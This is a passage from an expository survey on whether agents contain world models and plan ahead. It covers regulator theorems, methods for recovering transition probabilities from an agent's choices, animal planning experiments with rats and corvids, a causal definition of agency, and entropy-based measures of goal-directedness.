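Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine a more abstract version of the principle that does not require linearity but makes other strong assumptions. The environment must evolve independently of the controller, the controller must see the complete state of what it controls, and the whole system must end up in the target states wherever it starts. They find another of its assumptions hard to motivate.

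Their definition of a model resembles Rosen's modelling relation, because the model's state has to keep matching the system's as both change. A 12-hour clock face is a model of the 24-hour day in this sense. At 15:00 the hand points to 3, and an hour later, at 16:00, it points to 4. The labels "day" and "night" are not a model, because an hour after "day" the correct label could be either.

Baltieri and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any system with such a model as a reasoner that tracks its environment's hidden state. This reasoner is unusually limited, however, because its estimate changes with time but never in response to what it observes. A clock tracks the sun's position in the same way, without detecting the sun.

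### Beliefs that an observer supplies

The same four researchers then dropped most of these assumptions in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). Simulated creatures and simple robots often perform tasks with no apparent model, which seems to contradict Conant and Ashby. The paper resolves the conflict by changing what it means to have a model.

In this account, an observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a group that the system never leaves once it is inside. The theorem is that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. These beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and senses, and according to them its goal is always satisfied.

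A small thermostat illustrates this. At each step the room warms by 1°C if the heater is on and cools by 1°C if it is off. The thermostat then reads the temperature, switches the heater on at 19°C or off at 21°C, and leaves it alone at 20°C. If success means staying between 19°C and 21°C, the system can repeat four combinations forever:

| Heater | Temperature | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| on | 19°C | room warms to 20°C, heater stays on |
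| on | 20°C | room warms to 21°C, heater goes off |
| off | 21°C | room cools to 20°C, heater stays off |
| off | 20°C | room cools to 19°C, heater goes on |

The observer assigns to the "on" state the belief that the room is at 19°C or 20°C, and to the "off" state the belief that it is at 20°C or 21°C. These beliefs change as a reasoner's might. Someone who knew the heater was on and held the "on" belief would expect 20°C or 21°C next. If the reading is 21°C, the heater goes off, and the belief assigned to "off" includes 21°C. The definition allows forgetting. After a reading of 20°C, a perfect reasoner would know the temperature exactly, but the belief assigned to "on" still includes both 19°C and 20°C.

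The proof requires little more than this, because the beliefs are simply the repeating combinations renamed. The theorem therefore covers every successful regulator but reveals little about any of them. Virgo and colleagues apply it to a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can describe the doorstop as believing that the world is in one of the states from which the door will stay open. This model is trivial because the belief never changes. A detective who rules out suspects one by one is at the other extreme, because the beliefs that the theorem assigns would change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues expect many systems to fall between the two, but do not offer a way to measure how trivial a model is.

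The observer also has to choose where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which group of combinations explains its success. Two observers can therefore attribute different beliefs to the same device, though those beliefs still have to fit its behaviour. But calling the thermostat's "on" state a belief identifies no cause of its behaviour beyond the position of the switch. Chrisley's requirement that a prediction help cause the next state is stricter, and this theorem gives no reason to think a successful regulator meets it.

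### Reading probabilities from choices

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations of it. Richens and colleagues set out to show that agents that achieve a wide enough range of goals must have such representations. Their theorem concerns the environment's actual transition probabilities, the chances that each action in each state leads to each next state, so it does not depend on an observer's choice of interpretation.

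The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the probability of an action leading from one state to another doesn't change over time. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. "Fetch the key, unlock the door, come back" has depth 3. The agent's failure rate, d, is the largest fraction by which its chance of success can fall short of the best possible agent's, for any goal up to depth n. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and d is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time.

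Either-or goals make it possible to read the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.3. An experimenter gives the robot a choice of two ways to succeed:

- Press a green button, then push the closed door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Press a red button, then push the closed door ten times and have it open more than k times.

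The robot has to commit with its first press. If k is 2, green succeeds 38% of the time and red 62%, so red is better. If k is 3, green succeeds 65% of the time and red 35%, so green is better. The experimenter raises k from zero, sees the robot switch from red to green when k is 3 out of 10, and estimates the probability as 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

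An imperfect robot makes the estimate less precise. If d is 0.4, the robot may choose an option that succeeds at least 60% as often as the better one. It could therefore already choose green when k is 2, but it could not choose red when k is 3, so the estimate is either 0.2 or 0.3. In general, if P is the true probability, the error is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)))

For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the maximum error is 0.1 for an agent with d = 0 and 0.2 for one with d = 0.75. A depth of 51 corresponds to 25 attempts, each with two sub-goals, plus the button press. For any failure rate below 1, the maximum error approaches zero as the depth of the goals the agent can achieve increases. But the error can still be large relative to the probability of a rare event. At depth 51, the error for an event with a 1% chance can be as large as 2 percentage points even if the agent never falls short,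 so the agent may not need to know that the event is possible.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that depth is essential. It concerns agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, where the goal is for the next state to belong to some target set. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the target, but not how likely that is. If one way of pushing opens a door 30% of the time and another 20%, the best choice is the same as if the figures were 90% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices put no limit on any transition probability. If all actions had identical effects, for example, the same choices would be optimal whatever the probabilities were.

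Neither theorem gives a reason to expect a world model in the barometer switch or *Escherichia coli*. The first applies to agents that can take on many goals, while the switch performs one task and the bacterium follows an inherited rule.

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents gathered experience by acting at random for 500 to 10,000 steps, and the researchers then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' answers to either-or goals. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience. The average errors were:

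| Greatest goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption, yet the recovered model was still fairly accurate when the average failure rate was low. But the researchers had built the agents to learn a model of the environment and use it to choose actions. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone. It does not test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one.

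The agents' own mistakes probably explain why greater depth stopped helping. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action, an agent tries each about 100 times on average, so its estimates are imprecise, and deeper questions cannot correct them. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent acts consistently on mistaken beliefs about the world, the same questions recover its mistaken model. This would be useful for studying anticipation, since a system can act on a wrong prediction.

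### Randomness, hidden states and average success

The theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Allowing random choice requires a stricter limit on failure, with d below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between green and red would win half the time whatever the door's true probability, so the experimenter could not infer that probability from its choices. Below that limit, the agent has to favour the better option whenever the difference is large enough, and the experimenter can still find roughly where its preference changes.

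Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. An experimenter can have the robot choose between attempting a run of successes and a run of failures. If the true probability of success is 0.3, one success is less likely than three failures in a row (34%) but more likely than four (24%). These two choices alone place the probability between 0.276 and 0.318. As the goal depth n increases, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n in the original bound.

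The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. The agent only needs to make the right first choice. It can then move at random until it has happened to push the door often enough, and it may achieve the goal without any sign that it has done so. Cifuentes acknowledges that this seems counterintuitive and that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an agent to which every state looked the same would not need to know the probabilities.

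*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses goals that refer only to observations. The agent bets on whether something will be observed after a given series of actions. The paper also replaces the limit on failure at every goal with a limit on average failure. To perform well, the agent must then bet correctly in most cases where the odds are clearly uneven, but its bets do not reveal the odds. It might bet "yes" whether the chance is 60% or 90%.

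To recover the odds, Nayebi offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances run from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 percentage points, an agent that believes the event has a 62% chance bets on the event in six of the ten choices, so the experimenter estimates 0.6. Nayebi proves that if the agent chooses well on average, the average squared error of these estimates is small.

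He also proves that some tasks require memory. Suppose a barometer shows the same pressure on two evenings, but the pressure has been falling on one and rising on the other. If a front follows a fall 90% of the time and a rise 10% of the time, a device that uses only the current reading has to treat both evenings alike. Over equal numbers of such evenings, it wins half its bets on whether a front will come, while a device that remembers the direction wins 90%. One stored bit for "falling" or "rising" is enough, and a simple switch could hold it. The theorem therefore shows that the device must store something about the past, but not that it works out a future state from what it stores.

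Nayebi's results, like the others, apply only to what the tasks test. If no goal depends on the difference between two situations, an agent can succeed without representing that difference. This limits any claim that general ability requires a complete world model, because the range of tasks determines how much of the world the agent must model.

### A model that nothing consults

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy encodes a world model, but they state explicitly that they do not prove the agent uses it to plan. Their method uses only the policy, so a look-up table and a simulating controller that make identical choices would yield the same transition probabilities, although only the controller predicts anything while it runs.

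A table could pass all the tests in the proof without being very large. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 attempts per goal, k can take 26 values, which makes 52,000 either-or goals. The table can store the best first press for each goal in one bit. To carry out its choice, the agent also needs a way back to the state in question, and another 400 entries could list a suitable action for every starting state and destination. This agent would perform as well as possible on all 52,000 goals by reading stored entries, without comparing predicted outcomes.

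The full range of goals is far larger. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, meaning that its exponent grows exponentially. No physical table could hold a row for each goal at a depth of 51, so an agent that achieved them all would have to calculate at least some of its answers. It could do so in many ways, and nobody has shown that they must all include a separate model and a search.

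Compressing the small table suggests how a limit on size might favour an explicit model. For each of the 2,000 combinations, the table contains 26 answers, red up to some value of k and green from then on. A shorter program could store only the value at which the answer changes. Dividing that value by 25 gives an estimate of the transition probability, so the program's 2,000 stored numbers would be a rounded copy of the transition function. The program would make the same choices as the original table, but it would choose a button by comparing k with one of these numbers, which amounts to consulting a prediction.

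## Testing whether behaviour depends on its consequences

A look-up table and a planner can make identical choices as long as conditions stay the same. Psychologists had a similar difficulty working out why a laboratory rat presses a lever for food. The rat may expect the food, or past rewards may have made pressing its automatic response to the lever. To find out which, researchers reduce the value of the food and see whether the rat presses less before it can learn anything new about the lever.

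### Making the food unpleasant

This test is called outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) let hungry rats press a lever to earn one kind of food, either sugar pellets or mixed pellets, and gave them the other kind for free. Away from the lever, the researchers then made some rats ill after they ate the food they had earned, and a control group ill after they ate the free food. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it delivered no food.

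In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls. Both groups had fallen ill and both had eaten the two foods during training, so neither sickness nor a general dislike of food explains the difference. Later tests, in which the rats could earn food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

If training had only linked the sight of the lever to pressing it, that link would not include which food followed. An unpleasant experience with the food away from the lever could not weaken the link, because the rat had never pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked. The rat must therefore have combined two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant. Experimenters must withhold the food during the test, because otherwise each press would produce an unpleasant pellet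 and the rat could gradually learn to stop without predicting anything.

A version with two levers, each producing a different food, tests a choice between actions. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats ate their fill of one food and then had five minutes with both levers, neither of which produced food. They pressed less on the lever that had produced the food they had just eaten, whether or not they had received cocaine earlier.

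Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson adapted the test for scrub-jays, birds that hide food and recover it later. Each jay hid three peanuts and three pieces of dog kibble in each of two trays, then recovered the peanuts from one tray and the kibble from the other. The researchers took the trays away, removed the remaining food, and fed some of the jays kibble until they lost interest in it. These jays then searched the tray from which they had recovered the kibble, where the peanuts should still have been. Jays that had been fed peanuts instead searched the tray where the kibble should still have been. If the kibble-fed jays had simply preferred the tray they had more often experienced with peanuts, they would have searched the one where they had both hidden and recovered peanuts, because it had been paired with peanuts six times and the other tray only three.

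### When pressing becomes a habit

After long training, rats may keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. The usual explanation is that each rewarded press strengthens the link between the lever and pressing, until the lever alone can trigger the action. Rats tend to stay sensitive to the food's value if more presses reliably earn more food, but to become less sensitive if the lever delivers food only after unpredictable intervals, when pressing faster earns little extra.

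Some drugs speed up the shift to habit. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that had received amphetamine alone kept pressing the lever in a test without food, even after the food had made them ill. Yet across the drug groups, rats with an aversion to the food visited the food tray 39% as often as before, compared with 109% for rats without the aversion. An animal can therefore be sensitive to an outcome in one action and insensitive to it in another.

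*Stimulus control of habits* reports a similar result with two cues that each called for a different lever. The rats chose the correct lever for each cue, but while pressing produced no food, rats with an aversion to the food pressed as much as rats without one. Once pressing produced food again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others. If the researchers had run only the test with food, they might have mistaken this correction for foresight.

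### Hiding food for the next morning

A rat's lever produces food within seconds, but researchers who study planning in animals usually require the animal to act for a need it does not yet feel, in a new situation, and without gradual reinforcement of the right action. The first requirement rules out present hunger, which can make an animal gather food. The second rules out inherited behaviour, which can prepare an animal for a season it has never experienced, as when captive-bred warblers head in their parents' migratory direction wherever they grow up. The third rules out habits produced by repeated rewards.

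The first requirement comes from the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis that only humans can act for a future need that differs from their present one. Caroline Raby and colleagues tested it with scrub-jays in 2007. *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes how eight jays went without food overnight and spent each morning in one of two rooms. One room always contained breakfast and the other never did. After three mornings in each, the jays received whole pine nuts in the evening and could hide them in either room. They hid three times as many in the room without breakfast.

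The jays had eaten freely for most of that day, so they were probably not hungry when they hid the nuts. They also had only one chance to hide food, so they could not already have been rewarded for choosing the right room. But they might have disliked the room where they had gone hungry, or hidden food there because they linked it with hunger. A second experiment therefore provided breakfast in both rooms, peanuts in one and kibble in the other. The jays tended to hide each food in the room that had not provided it.

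The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested a simpler explanation that fits both results. Jays may tend to store a food wherever they have found little of it, which would spread out their supplies and protect the food from thieves. A jay with this tendency needs to remember each room but doesn't need to expect anything about the next day.

In *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) designed an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. Nine Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation for nine days, while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. A compartment that had peanuts on day 1 therefore had macadamias on day 4 and peanuts on day 7, and was due to have macadamias on day 10. A jay that anticipated day 10 should hide peanuts there, because only macadamias would be available,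 whereas a jay that evened out past supplies should hide macadamias, because it had found them there once and peanuts twice.

The jays did neither. In this experiment and in a second one that alternated food with no food, an even spread across the compartments described their behaviour best. The result does not support planning, but it also does not show that Raby's jays were following Shettleworth's rule. These jays were a different species, and a bird that cannot combine a two-day cycle with a three-day one might still expect breakfast in a room where it has always had breakfast.

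### Ravens, tools and tokens

Other critics suspected that food-hiding birds have specialised abilities that work only for hiding food. *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) therefore used two tasks that wild ravens do not perform. Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each task.

In the tool task, a raven had five trials to learn that a certain stone released a reward from an apparatus, and it could also find out that some other objects did not work. The next day it saw the apparatus with food inside but had no stone. An hour later, in a different place, it chose from a tray that held the stone and three useless objects, and the apparatus was brought back 15 minutes after that. In the trading task, the ravens first had 35 trials of training to exchange a token for food with a person. Later tests lengthened the delay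 or added a small, immediate reward to the tray.

| Test | Stone | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | chosen and used 43 times out of 56 | chosen and exchanged 111 times out of 144 |
| 17-hour delay | chosen and used 16 times out of 18 | chosen and exchanged 23 times out of 24 |
| 15-minute delay, small reward on the tray | chosen 31 times out of 42 | chosen 41 times out of 56 |
| No delay, small reward on the tray | chosen 42 times out of 42 | chosen 56 times out of 56 |

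One raven found a way to open the apparatus without the stone, which lowered the first figure. The ravens chose the useful object in every first trial of a task, eight in all. Choosing at random from four objects would produce this result about once in 65,000 attempts. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that habit cannot explain success on a first trial. They also argue that the ravens took the delay into account, since an object with a fixed attraction should be equally tempting with or without a wait.

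Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the experiment with a learning rule that contains no prediction of future events. When an action B in a situation S leads to a situation S′, the rule updates two numbers:

change in v = α × (u′ + w′ − v)

change in w = α × (u′ + w′ − w)

Here v is the learned value of doing B in S, and w is the learned value of S itself. The inborn value of S′ is u′, its learned value is w′, and α is the speed of learning. Because w′ appears in both equations, value spreads backwards from a reward to whatever regularly precedes it. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement.

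In Lind's simulations, α is 0.2 and the main reward is worth 6. If all learned values of situations start at zero, the first exchange raises the value of meeting the person to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The second raises the value of the token to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. After 35 exchanges, ignoring the small amount Lind subtracts for each action, the token is worth about 5.98, nearly as much as the main reward. The small reward on the tray is worth only 2. A raven that learned in this way would usually choose the token on the first test, whatever happened afterwards.

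The simulated ravens behaved like the real ones in most respects, but they did worse with the stone and chose the small reward over the token less often. Lind also offers an explanation for the effect of the delay. With no delay, every choice of the useful object could lead directly to food. With a delay, the raven took the object from the tray without reward and got food only when it used the object later. The test without a delay also came last, after many more rewarded trials.

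Hampton (2019) likewise concludes in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* that the raven experiment does not demonstrate planning. *Great apes can defer exchange* reports that chimpanzees and orangutans kept an object and later exchanged it for food, but acknowledges that they may have chosen the object simply because training had heavily reinforced it.

Osvath and Kabadayi defended their conclusion in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018). According to Lind, they define flexible planning as making decisions about a future that the animal cannot currently sense, in a domain for which it has no predisposition. Lind's simulated ravens also meet this definition. The definition doesn't specify how the animal must reach its decision, whereas planning in the stricter sense requires evaluating predicted consequences.

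Outcome devaluation could help to show whether a raven chooses the token because it expects a particular food. In Lind's equations, v is a single number with no record of which reward produced it. If researchers made the main reward unpleasant elsewhere, a raven that learned this way would choose the token as often as before, at least until it exchanged one for the unpleasant food. A raven that expected that particular food would immediately choose the token less often. Lind recommends testing without rewards for a similar reason, to prevent the animals from learning during the test.

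*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) tested a more specific choice. A crow saw a baited apparatus, chose from five objects 5 minutes later, and got access to the apparatus 10 minutes after that. The crows chose the tool that suited the task ahead, so a general attraction to useful objects does not explain their choices. They might still have learned a rule that linked the sight of each apparatus to a tool. De Mahy and colleagues published a critical comment on the study, and *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour* is the reply.

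In *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, Davies and Clayton (2024) consider the evidence strongest for corvids, the family that includes jays, ravens and crows. But they call the whole field highly controversial and note that Canada jays failed a version of the breakfast test. Clayton took part in both the jay and crow experiments. In *Episodic memory in animals?*, Zentall (2025) still counts the scrub-jay, ape and raven results as evidence of planning for future needs.

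### A causal definition of an agent

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as a designed plug, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so by this definition it is not an agent.

They illustrate the definition with a mouse on three squares of ice. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

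0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left gives 0.30. If someone makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, the figures for left and right swap, and the mouse should aim for the side less likely to have the cheese. A mouse whose policy depends on the effects of its choices would switch to left, provided it could find out about the ice, while a mouse that always heads for the likelier side would keep choosing right.

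Because the definition includes this proviso, Kenton and colleagues change the mechanism, meaning the rule that connects the events. The ice stays slippery on every trial, the mouse has time to learn, and the researcher compares its policy before the change with the one it eventually settles on. Moving the mouse or the cheese during a single trial would change only one event, after the mouse had already settled on its policy.

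Further interventions show what the mouse is trying to achieve. The researcher can make the mouse equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The researcher can also stop the mouse's choice from affecting its position. If the mouse's policy still changes when its choice has no effects, the change has some other cause. Kenton and colleagues prove that a complete set of such experiments correctly identifies every decision and goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

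Kenton and colleagues' definition is less strict than outcome devaluation in one respect, because it lets the system relearn. The rats in *Stimulus control of habits* kept pressing at first despite their aversion to the food, and pressed less once the food returned. They failed the devaluation test, but they eventually changed their policy in the way that Kenton and colleagues look for. The definition therefore identifies systems that adapt to consequences, whether or not those systems predict them.

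Which process adapts also matters. A trained reinforcement learning policy usually stays fixed after training, so on its own it is not an agent by this definition. The training process is an agent, because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy. Likewise, a thermostat is not an agent, but the engineers who would redesign it are. Kenton and colleagues consider this distinction an advantage of the definition, since simple systems often owe much of their apparent purpose to whatever created them.

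*E. coli* fits the same pattern. In the experiment that reversed the order of warmth and low oxygen, the population largely lost its old response to warmth, but no single cell is known to have changed its own. The candidate for an agent is therefore the lineage together with natural selection and not, as far as anyone knows, the cell. To confirm that the lineage's behaviour depends on its consequences, researchers would need a second population in which the response to warmth had no effect on growth. If that population also lost the response, the loss would not have depended on the consequences.

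*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines a machine as an agent if an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs used to solve a decision problem with a partly hidden state. How the machine came about doesn't matter, and a fixed policy or a single cell could qualify. But even a machine with no outputs, which can't influence anything, can be interpreted as influencing the hidden state. Such an interpretation is therefore not evidence that a machine would respond to changed consequences.

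### Reactive behaviour that looks like planning

Some tasks seem to require planning because the moves must be made in the right order. In the Tower of London, a clinical test of planning, a person moves three coloured beads between pegs that can hold one, two and three beads, trying to reach a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. *No Plan, Yet Human* (Migacev, Mengers and colleagues, 2026) tests AICON, a robot-control program that never looks ahead, on this task.

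AICON tracks the current board, which beads can move and which places are free. At each step it calculates how a slight change in its choice of move would reduce the difference between the board and the target, and it picks the move with the strongest effect. The effect can be direct, as when a red bead goes straight to its place, or indirect, as when removing a blue bead frees a yellow one underneath. The calculated effects are weak when they depend on a long chain of preparatory moves. The program also does poorly when steps towards one part of the target interfere with another.

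Migacev and colleagues compared its performance with records of people who had attempted the same 24 problems. These were 155 healthy people, 51 with Parkinson's disease, 29 with mild cognitive impairment and 60 who had had a stroke. For comparison, they also used search programs that explore every possible sequence of moves, and measured difficulty by the number of arrangements visited. The better program searched from the start and the target at the same time until the two searches met.

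The researchers tested whether the same problems were hard for each program and for people. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of problem pairs whose order of difficulty was the same for the program and for people, minus the share whose order was reversed. They adjusted two of AICON's settings on 22 problems, tested it on the remaining two, and repeated this for 120 different test pairs.

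For healthy people, the two-way search did at least as well as AICON. AICON did better for all three patient groups, and its advantage over the comparison methods was statistically significant for Parkinson's disease and stroke. An earlier paper on AICON had noted that AICON's failures resembled those of people with Parkinson's. Migacev and colleagues conclude that people rely more on reactive strategies when their capacity to plan is reduced.

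That explanation is plausible, but the search programs were a poor model of human planning. Other researchers have found that planners that adjust how far they look ahead match healthy people best, and that exhaustive search matches them poorly. A planner that looked only a move or two ahead might predict the patients' difficulties as well as AICON does. All the human results also come from one data set, and AICON's predictions were least reliable among the hardest problems, where planning should matter most.

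AICON also differs from a habit. Its rules describe what each move does to the board, and its choices depend on the target. If someone changed the target halfway through a problem, its next move could change without retraining. It would then show the immediate sensitivity to outcomes that overtrained rats lack, although it never compares one sequence of moves with another.

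## Scoring how goal-directed a system is

AICON and an overtrained rat are hard to classify as either having goals or not. Some researchers therefore treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, and score a system by how well a goal predicts its behaviour.

### The intentional stance

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and the system's construction. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what such an agent would do. For Dennett, attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it.

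Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare three examples in *Agents and Devices*. A falling stone is better described without a goal, because Newton's laws predict the curve of its path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating below 19°C" and "keep the room near 19°C" are about equally simple. For a game-playing computer, they use the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network is entirely reactive, because it can choose strong moves without searching ahead. But a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. On this approach, a system can be an agent without modelling the future.

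### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. They moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and asked which of two kinds of description better predicted its path. A "device" chooses each move by a fixed rule from its last move and the kind of square in front of it. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

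P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

The table gives each path a score under each description, equal to −ln of the probability that the description assigns to the path. A lower score means a better fit, and each unit of difference between two descriptions multiplies the odds in favor of the lower-scoring one by about 2.7.

| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
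|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The odds are about 940 to 1 that the triangle going straight to a balloon is an agent. The random path is classed as a device with a probability of 92%, but this figure is misleading because the calculation allows only two descriptions, agent and device, and both score worse than guessing. Giving each of the four directions an equal chance would carry a penalty of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is lower than the penalty for either description.

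The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. This path scored 64.5 as a device, 92.1 as an agent with a single goal, and 30.3 as an agent that occasionally changes its goal, where a lower score means a better fit. An observer who considers only single-goal agents would therefore classify the triangle as a device, while one who also considers agents that change goals would classify it as an agent.

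### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a continuous score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The score is calculated for a given utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome based on its desirability. It measures how much better someone could predict the system's actions by assuming that the system pursues high utility than by guessing.

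A utility function alone does not predict behaviour, because a system may pursue a goal well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that a policy could achieve. For each one, they take the policy that reaches it with the highest entropy, meaning the one whose actions are otherwise as random as possible. This is the least committed prediction, since it assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. For a single choice, it has the form:

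q(action) = exp(β × utility of the action) / sum of exp(β × utility) over all actions

The number β sets how strongly the policy favours high utility. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. The score uses whichever β predicts the system best. For a choice among n actions, it is:

score = average of ln q(action taken) − ln(1/n)

The second term is what a uniform guess would achieve. The score for several choices is the sum of their individual scores. Scores are measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

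Suppose a system chooses between an action with utility 1 and another with utility 0. If it takes the better action nine times in ten, the best prediction gives that action a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a β of about 2.2. The score is then:

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = 0.37

A prediction of 99% would score only 0.22, because it gives too little probability to the misses. Other rates of choosing the better action give:

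| Better action chosen | Best β | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| always | infinite | 0.69 |
| 9 times in 10 | 2.2 | 0.37 |
| 8 times in 10 | 1.4 | 0.19 |
| half the time | 0 | 0 |
| 1 time in 10 | −2.2 | 0.37 |

The last row shows that a system that reliably avoids high utility gets as high a score as one that reliably pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and they note that a minus sign could mark such cases. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions.

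With only two actions, the average utility already fixes the policy, so the entropy rule matters only when there are more. If a third action also has utility 0, the highest-entropy policy that succeeds nine times in ten gives each of the two bad actions a probability of 5%. The score is 0.70 nats out of a possible 1.10, even if the system always makes the same mistake, because the two bad actions have equal utility and the goal can't be used to predict which one the system will choose.

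### When nobody knows the goal

An observer often suspects that a system has a goal but doesn't know which one. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for a family of utility functions and keep the highest. If utility could depend on the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation would get the maximum score, because some utility function would reward exactly what it does. The observer therefore limits the family to utility functions over variables that the actions affect, such as whether a mouse gets cheese.

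They prove that if a system can influence next week only through tomorrow's state, its score for tomorrow is at least as high as its score for next week, provided that the family includes every utility function over each. An observer can therefore find signs of a distant goal without waiting for the distant outcome. But a high score for tomorrow does not show that the system is aiming at anything later.

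MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system started in the top left corner and had to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge. Wind sometimes pushed it towards the cliff. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each size.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual goal | Best score for any goal found |
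|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. The values in the right-hand column stay high because the best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour looked like the pursuit of a narrower goal. In the first row, the search found a utility function that predicted the behaviour less well than the real one. The search adjusts a small neural network step by step and can stop short of the best answer, so its result is a lower bound.

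In the other experiment, the system followed the best policy but took random actions at a fixed rate. Its score for the actual goal was 2.4 when 10% of actions were random and 0.2 when 50% were. The score probably fell so far from 37.8 because the system was as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas the least committed policy makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. A system can therefore get a low score because its errors do not follow the assumed pattern.

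### What equal scores hide

The score depends only on the probability of each action in each situation. The look-up table, the barometer switch and the simulating controller act alike in the heated room, so they get the same score for keeping it at 20°C, although only the controller makes predictions. A habit and an action chosen for its outcome would also score the same until someone devalued the outcome.

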